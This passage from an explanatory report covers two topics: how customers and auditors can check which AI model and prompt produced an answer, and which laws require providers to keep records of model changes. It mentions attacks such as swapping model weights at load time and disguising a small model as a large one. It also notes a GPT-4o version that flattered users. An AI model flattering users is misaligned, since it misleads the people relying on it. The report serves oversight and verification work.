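5. The answer "routine" comes back over the same encrypted connection.

The key has to be part of the signed evidence. Otherwise, a server could present reassuring evidence and then have the program encrypt the complaint for a different machine, as AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* points out.

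The measurement also has to cover the weights. If the measured software loads whatever weight file it finds, the chip will sign the same measurement for a large model and a small one. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits describes an attack it built that swaps a model's weights as a server loads them. One remedy is for the measured software to hash the weight file and refuse any file not on an approved list. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes another, a reference design that keeps the weights encrypted and gives the server the key only after it passes attestation.

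System prompts and settings need to be included in the measurement too. Otherwise, a new length limit like the one in Claude Code would leave it unchanged. Attestation cannot show that the software works well. Claude Code's deletion bug was in an official release, so a server running it would have passed attestation, though customers could have seen which release they were using.

The protection reduces throughput only slightly if the provider sets it up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with the protection on and off. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The largest model tested had 397 billion parameters.

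Poorly configured software lost 30% to 40%, partly because every command to the GPU has to pass through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long as without protection. Bundling them into one reduced the penalty to 4%.

On the older H100 GPU, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured losses of 4% to 8%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found a loss of 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works.

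Customers have to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the server, even though the server is often in a building run by the provider they want to check. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's H100 protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge a measurement for any software.

### What Apple's servers attest to

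The best-known service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to record measurements of all the code on its servers in an append-only log and to publish the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. If Apple secretly installed other software on a server, iPhones would not send requests to that server.

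Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a phone may accept a release that nobody outside the company has examined yet.

Apple's promise to publish measurements applies to code. The company also protects the model files on its servers against tampering, but it does not say in its description of PCC whether the public log includes hashes of the weights. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's revised PCC guide has a chapter on settings and downloaded files that can change how a server behaves after it has started. Matching code measurements therefore do not prove that two answers came from the same weights.

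This matters less for Apple's purpose, privacy, because the code determines whether a server deletes a request and whether Apple's staff can read it. Someone who wants to know which model answered would also need a hash of the weights and test results published under that hash.

Users still have to trust Apple to install genuine hardware. The company takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers arrive at a data center. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over setting up PCC for the year to April 2026, and its report appears in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

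Apple has since extended PCC to Google's data centers, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that components that could leak user data must be backed by evidence from chips made by at least two independent vendors, so one compromised vendor should not be enough to defeat an iPhone's checks. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

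Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed parts of it, including its transparency log. *OpenPcc* (2026) still describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify, because outsiders cannot inspect the server software. Google has said it plans to give outsiders more ways to check. Anthropic has published only an outline of its own design.

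### A proof of the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. When the complaint arrives, the provider runs the model, keeps every intermediate value and uses them to construct a proof. The customer's program receives the answer "routine" with the proof and checks the proof against the commitment, without having to trust a chip.

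The check can be much faster than the original calculation because the program does not have to repeat it. Most of a model's work consists of adding up long lists of products, and many provers handle these with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the provider claims that the values of

$$f(x,y)=1+2x+3xy$$

add up to 11 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The two sides would proceed as follows:

1. The provider adds up the values over *y* and sends the result, $g(x)=2+7x$. The customer's program checks that $g(0)+g(1)=2+9=11$.
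2. The program picks a random number for *x*, say 5, and calculates $g(5)=37$. The provider now has to show that $f(5,0)+f(5,1)=37$. It sends $h(y)=11+15y$, and the program checks that $11+26=37$.
3. The program picks a random *y*, say 4, and calculates $h(4)=71$. It then needs only one value of the original function, $f(5,4)=1+10+60=71$, which matches.

If the provider had falsely claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so with a random *x* from a huge range, the provider would almost certainly be left with another false claim after each round, until the last check exposed the error. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In a real proof, the commitment lets the program check the final value without seeing the weights.

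The provider's side of the work is expensive. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that proving it took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. They also collected figures from the developers of these systems:

| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens of input |
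| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

Attestable, a startup that announced its funding in August 2026, is far ahead on these numbers. According to noze, its results depend on a prover that handles at most 16,000 tokens and converts the model's main multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers. Attestable has not named its proof system, so cryptographers cannot assess how hard its proofs would be to fake.

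Older estimates can overstate how slow the method is. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That calculation assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token, whereas newer systems such as DeepProve prove the whole answer at once.

Researchers are also looking for faster proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not remove the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's calculation. However, the lightweight proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's. It also exposes some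 of the weights and could miss a change outside the revealed path.

Even a full proof shows only that the committed weights produced the answer. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could choose weights that take up as much space as a large model but do the work of a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid. Customers can protect themselves by insisting on test scores for the same commitment, since those scores would measure the disguised small model. The scores should also come from the version that the provider proves, which is usually a whole-number approximation of the original model.

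Programming errors can also undermine the mathematical guarantee. In the zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues used for one experiment, someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim being proved.

### Why the same weights give different answers

An auditor who has the weights could send the complaint through the model again and compare the answers, but they can differ even when the provider and the auditor are both honest.

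*LLM-42* (2026) traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer rounds to four digits after each step,

$$(1000+0.4)+0.4=1000,\qquad 1000+(0.4+0.4)=1001.$$

A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it processes the complaint together with 30 other requests than when it processes the complaint alone. Different types of GPU, or different software, can also change the order. The effect on the tokens' scores is tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

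*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often this happens on two small Llama models. Changing the number of requests processed together changed between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens. If the rate is 0.5% and each token is equally at risk, the chance that an answer of 200 tokens stays identical is

$$0.995^{200}\approx0.37.$$

So nearly two in three answers would differ somewhere. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared answers from several hosts with those from its own copies of two models, always taking the most probable token. None of the answers to 100 prompts matched exactly.

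Engineers can remove much of this variation. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, now offer a mode that keeps the order of additions the same however many requests the GPU is handling. *LLM-42* generates tokens in the usual fast way, recalculates them in a fixed order before the user sees them, and goes back if any differ. *MarginGate* saves work by rechecking only where the top candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. These methods help a provider reproduce its own answers, but an auditor with a different type of GPU may still get slightly different numbers.

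### Repeating a sample of requests

Auditors can allow for small differences. One method in *DiFR* requires the provider to share its random seed, the starting number that determines every random choice the software makes. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 73%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "urgent" if the number is below 0.73 and "routine" otherwise. If it draws 0.80 for this complaint, it answers "routine".

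The auditor uses the same seed and also gets 0.80. Rounding might move the boundary from 0.730 to 0.731, but the answer is still "routine". A cheaper model that gave "urgent" a probability of 85% would have answered "urgent" with the same draw, and the auditor would have noticed. The two models' answers would differ only when the draw fell between 0.73 and 0.85, which is 12% of the time, but over 50 similar complaints the chance of at least one mismatch would be above 99%.

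TOPLOC compares activations, the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. The provider saves a compressed record of them while generating the text, and the auditor recalculates them. Rounding differences would make an ordinary hash useless, so TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which changes only slightly when the numbers change slightly. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while the full values for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take about 262,000. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

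Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the model had to write one token at a time, while the auditor already has the finished text and can process all its tokens together. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking with TOPLOC can be up to 100 times faster. That project trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on answers generated by computers that the organizers did not control. The organizers checked random samples, rewarded valid work and penalized invalid work.

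If a provider substitutes a share *q* of its answers and an auditor checks *n* random ones, the chance of finding at least one substitute is

$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

assuming that each check is accurate. For a provider that swaps 5% of its answers, 59 checks give a 95% chance. For one that swaps 1%, the auditor needs 299. The audit therefore gives good evidence about the provider's general conduct, but it settles what happened to this particular complaint only if the complaint was in the sample.

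The provider must also save its records before it knows which requests the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could rerun those requests on the right model. For the same reason, the auditor has to check the answers customers received. The provider could confirm those answers by giving each customer a signed receipt.

The customer has to trust the auditor, which a zero-knowledge proof would not require. The provider has to trust the auditor with its weights, and customers may not want anyone else to read their prompts. The auditor can also miss changes small enough to look like rounding.

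### Who can use these methods now

Most business customers currently have much weaker evidence. According to noze, customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers many companies' models, have to turn on logging themselves. The logs contain the prompts and answers but do not prove which weights the service used.

Customers of open models have the most ways to check which model they are using. They can download the weights, calculate the hash and run the model on rented servers with attestation, or rerun a sample of a host's answers. Some hosts already sell protected endpoints, but buyers need to check which version of the model they are getting. For example, Chutes offers a "turbo" TEE version of Gemma 4 31B that uses 4-bit weights to save time and money. A correct attestation would show the hash of the 4-bit file, which differs from the hash of Google's original.

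Customers of a closed model need the developer's cooperation to prove which model produced an answer. Attestation is the most practical way to cover every answer because it slows a well-configured server by a few percent. Rerunning a sample of requests suits a regulator or an auditor who already has access to the weights. Even without the faster check, repeating 1% of requests would add about 1% to the computing work. Zero-knowledge proofs currently make most sense for small models, or for a few important decisions where nobody is willing to trust a chip maker or an auditor.

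Providers would have to disclose different things for each method:

| Method | What customers need | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Hashes of the weights, prompt and settings; server software they can inspect | Test results for the same hashes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights, the model's structure and a proof for each answer | Test results for the same commitment |
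| Recomputation | A signed receipt for each answer | The weights, software, settings and seeds, and the sampled prompts and answers |

A developer could provide all of this without publishing its weights. However, it could no longer change a model unnoticed, because even a harmless update to the weights would change the hash or commitment that customers receive.

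## What laws and regulators require to be recorded

Some laws require companies to keep records of what their AI systems did or how they changed, but neither US nor EU law generally requires AI developers to give customers hashes, receipts or proofs. How much a record-keeping rule protects a track record depends on what companies must record, who may see it, how long they must keep it, and whether later alterations could be detected.

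Suppose, as a test, that a provider adds a line to a chatbot's system prompt on December 1, 2026, and restores the original text on December 4. In December 2027, someone outside the company wants to confirm that this happened. Copies of the prompt from November and January would be identical, so they need a record from the days when the line was in place and a reason to trust it.

### Stockbrokers' records

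US stockbrokers have some of the strictest record-keeping duties. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep daily records of trades for six years, and order tickets and business communications for three. For years, firms that kept these records electronically had to use "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase.

Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that many brokers ran their businesses on systems that they updated constantly, so they needed a separate write-once, read-many (WORM) copy for the regulator. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm use an ordinary, editable system if it keeps a full audit trail.

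Suppose a clerk records a purchase of 500 shares and later corrects it to 5,000. With WORM storage, the original entry stays and the firm adds a second one. With an audit trail, the main record may show only 5,000, but the system also keeps the old figure, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it. The SEC requires the firm to be able to recreate the original if someone alters, overwrites or erases it, so both methods produce an as-was record. Firms had to comply by May 3, 2023, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*.

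The audit trail can miss short-lived changes. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that it applies only to the final version of a required record. For example, the trail covers the daily list of purchases and sales that a broker must keep, but not every update to that list during the day.

Regulators can demand the records in a usable electronic format, but the public cannot see them. The firm also keeps the audit trail, without the outside witnesses that a public log has, so a dishonest administrator could perhaps alter the record and the trail together. The threat of punishment discourages this. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms that had failed to preserve staff messages.

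If the chatbot in the example answered a broker's customers, the broker would have to keep those answers for three years. An SEC examiner could read the chatbot's answers from that week in December 2027. If the added line instructed it to favor the firm's own funds, the examiner could probably tell from the answers. But the rule does not list system prompts as required records, so the examiner might not be able to tell whether the prompt or the model had changed. If it did list them, the firm would have to produce both versions of the prompt with their dates.

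The rule covers brokers but not their suppliers. It places no duties on an AI developer that sells a chatbot to a broker or on a data company that collects brokers' recommendations, as Thomson did for I/B/E/S.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. That process suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months, so since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without filing a new application each time, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

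A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. For example, the plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as the new version still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If a retrained version finds only 90%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The plan sets the test before anyone knows the result, as registration does for a clinical trial.

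The FDA's December 2024 guidance on these plans is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations," so it creates no duties itself. But the law still requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change outside its authorized plan, and selling the changed device without one is illegal. The agency updated the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the updated version also covers labeling and the manufacturer's duties under the FDA's quality rules.

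Those quality rules matter most for the track record because they require a manufacturer to review, approve and document a design change before introducing it, even if the manufacturer has no change control plan. The manufacturer must keep the records for the device's expected life, and at least two years after releasing it. Another FDA regulation requires time-stamped audit trails for electronic records and forbids changes that hide earlier entries. The FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, so in practice the requirement offers less protection than its wording suggests.

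If the chatbot were part of a medical device, for example to turn scan results into a written report, the manufacturer would have to document both the Tuesday and Friday changes. An FDA inspector could then find out a year later what had happened. Hospitals and patients usually could not, because the manufacturer's change files are confidential.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market. Its strictest record-keeping duties are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade students. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the law postponing them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December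 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into certain products already subject to EU safety rules, such as toys.

From then on, high-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and major modifications. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market, including a description of relevant changes they made during its life. National authorities can ask for both the logs and the documentation. Following an idea from medical device regulation, the Act does not require a new assessment when a system that keeps learning changes in ways the provider specified in the original assessment.

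These duties would not apply to the chatbot's prompt change, even if the chatbot screened job applicants, because the provider made the change a year before the duties begin. If the provider made the same change in the week of December 7, 2027, the duties would apply, but the provider could delete the logs in June 2028. By December 2028, an investigator might have only the documentation that must be kept for ten years. It would mention the change only if the provider had considered three days with a different prompt "relevant".

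The Act also does not specifically require logs that show later edits. Its security requirements concern unauthorized tampering by outsiders. Neither these requirements nor NIST's definition of data integrity covers a provider that edits its own log.

The postponement also makes it harder to check which systems are exempt. Most systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. To check in 2030 whether a hiring system is still exempt, an authority would need to know what the system was like in 2027, when the provider had no duty to keep records showing this.

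### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude come under a different part of the AI Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested them and keep this documentation up to date. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers must give the documentation to authorities on request, and a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless their models are powerful enough to be classified as a "systemic risk" under the Act.

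On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus has expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

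The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance another way. Signatories promise to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years after the model's release, which makes the documentation an as-was record. They also promise to protect it from "unintended alterations", which again does not cover deliberate ones.

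For the most powerful models, signatories must also send the AI Office a safety report, which includes the system prompt. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training has made the model much more capable. If a signatory causes this by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Each update comes with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

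A reader of these reports could therefore trace a major change but not necessarily a minor one. If the line added on Tuesday disabled a safeguard against questions about biological weapons, the provider would have to update its report first, and the AI Office would still have the evidence in December 2027. If the line only asked for shorter answers, the provider would have no reason to update the report. If the AI Office then asked about the prompt, the provider would risk a fine by lying, but it could truthfully answer that it had not kept the old versions. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 was a minor change of this kind, and it still made the product slightly worse.

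### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

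Anyone can read these reports, an advantage over files that only SEC examiners or FDA inspectors can see. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

However, the law does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to report, so each company sets its own threshold. Hardly any company would set it low enough to include a three-day change to a system prompt. An outsider who searched the published reports in December 2027 would almost certainly find nothing about such a change, and the company would not have broken the law.

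SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published one prompt as its safeguard while secretly using a weaker one could violate that provision, but enforcement would depend on someone discovering the substitution.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers":

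- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

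Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not a law, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. The text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

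The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

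An auditor hired on December 31 would start 27 days after the provider restored its prompt, and would learn of the change only if the company had kept records and chose to share them. A company could have all four layers in place without saving old prompts or publishing any of the auditor's findings. If it falsely advertised that it had hired an auditor, it might face a claim under ordinary consumer protection law, but the claim would not produce the missing record.

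The federal government also reviews some leading models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. The administration has not released the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what records it requires. In a September 9 letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged Trump to publish it.

### Who could prove the change?

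The rules give quite different results for the same three days:

| Rule | Who may see the records | How long companies keep them | Must a later alteration show? | Could an outsider prove the change a year later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Regulators | Three or six years | Yes | Perhaps, from the chatbot's answers |
| FDA rules | FDA inspectors | Expected life of the device, at least two years | Yes, but the FDA enforces this selectively | Yes, for an inspector |
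| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | National authorities | Logs six months, documents ten years | Not specifically | Only if the provider thought it relevant |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, with the Code | AI Office | Ten years for documentation | Signatories keep old versions | Only if it undermined the safety report |
| SB 53 | The public, with some details removed | Five years for the removed details | Not specifically | Very unlikely |
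| White House accord | The company, its board and its auditor | No set period | No | Only with the company's help |

The FDA's rules are the best at capturing changes because they cover the change itself. Most of the others cover either the system's outputs or a general description of the model, so a prompt that is used only briefly can go unrecorded. In the table, "outsider" mostly means a government official. None of the six rules gives an ordinary customer or researcher a dependable way to find out about a change.

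### The case against heavier duties

Companies object first to the cost of record-keeping rules, and brokers' experience shows that a badly designed rule can impose costs for decades before anyone changes it. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2022), brokers had long thought that WORM storage brought little benefit. The 2022 amendments could reduce the need for separate record-keeping systems for the business and the regulator, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

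For AI, the cost depends mostly on whether a company has to store every conversation or only the versions of its system. Suppose a provider gives a billion answers a day. If an average conversation takes up 4,000 bytes, storing all of them for a year requires about 1,460 terabytes. Saving a 32-byte version code for each answer requires about 12 terabytes. A full copy of a 20,000-byte system prompt, saved ten times a day, requires

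$$20{,}000\times10\times365=73{,}000{,}000\text{ bytes},$$

or 73 megabytes, which is less than many phone apps.

Providers have to pay for labor as well as storage. A large provider may use different prompts for different groups of users at the same time, perhaps 40 at once. Someone has to match each answer to the prompt that produced it and prepare the records for inspectors. This is harder for a small company than for Google, which is one reason to limit heavier duties to large developers, as SB 53 mostly does.

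Security is a stronger objection to some records than to others. A published system prompt may help people get around a model's safeguards, and a large archive of private conversations would attract thieves. Long retention also conflicts with customers' interest in having their data deleted. But a company can publish the date of a change and a cryptographic commitment to the text, and show the prompt only to an auditor. The same method can protect trade secrets. SB 53 already works partly this way, because the public sees the redacted report while the company must keep the original.

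The most serious objection is that paperwork could delay safety fixes. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's permission to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, it might have stayed in use for weeks instead of days. Change control plans avoid this delay only for changes the manufacturer foresaw, and providers cannot foresee every new jailbreak.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for every update, but a weak one against recording updates. Software can save the old prompt, the new prompt and the time of the change as it makes the change. A provider could explain an emergency fix to the regulator a day or two later. The Code of Practice requires a new risk assessment before release only when a change undermines the existing safety argument, so most fixes that make a model safer should not have to wait for one.

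### The case for heavier duties

When the law doesn't require a provider to keep records, the provider usually controls the only evidence. In 2025, xAI blamed rogue employees and a bad update for Grok's altered prompts, and nobody outside the company could check that explanation. DeepSeek rewrote an entry in its change log but kept the old date. Both cases left the public with an incomplete record, which can happen even when a company falsifies nothing.

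Better records would also benefit honest companies. Some people accused Thomson of manipulating analysts' histories, when the main cause of the changes was probably a badly maintained translation table. With a full audit trail, Thomson could have shown which clerk overwrote which line, and when, instead of arguing about it for months.

Another weakness of voluntary records is that a company that publishes 40 changes can look less reliable than a competitor that makes just as many and publishes none, so customers may choose the competitor. Requiring every large provider to publish its changes would remove this disadvantage.

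Companies already keep most of their code in version control, software that saves each edit with its date and author. Using it for prompts and settings too, and keeping the saved versions for several years, would cost far less than storing conversations. If regulators required only that companies be able to recreate what was running on a given date, as the SEC now does for brokers' records, each company could choose its own technology. Inspectors would have to test this from time to time by picking a past date and asking for the prompt used that day.
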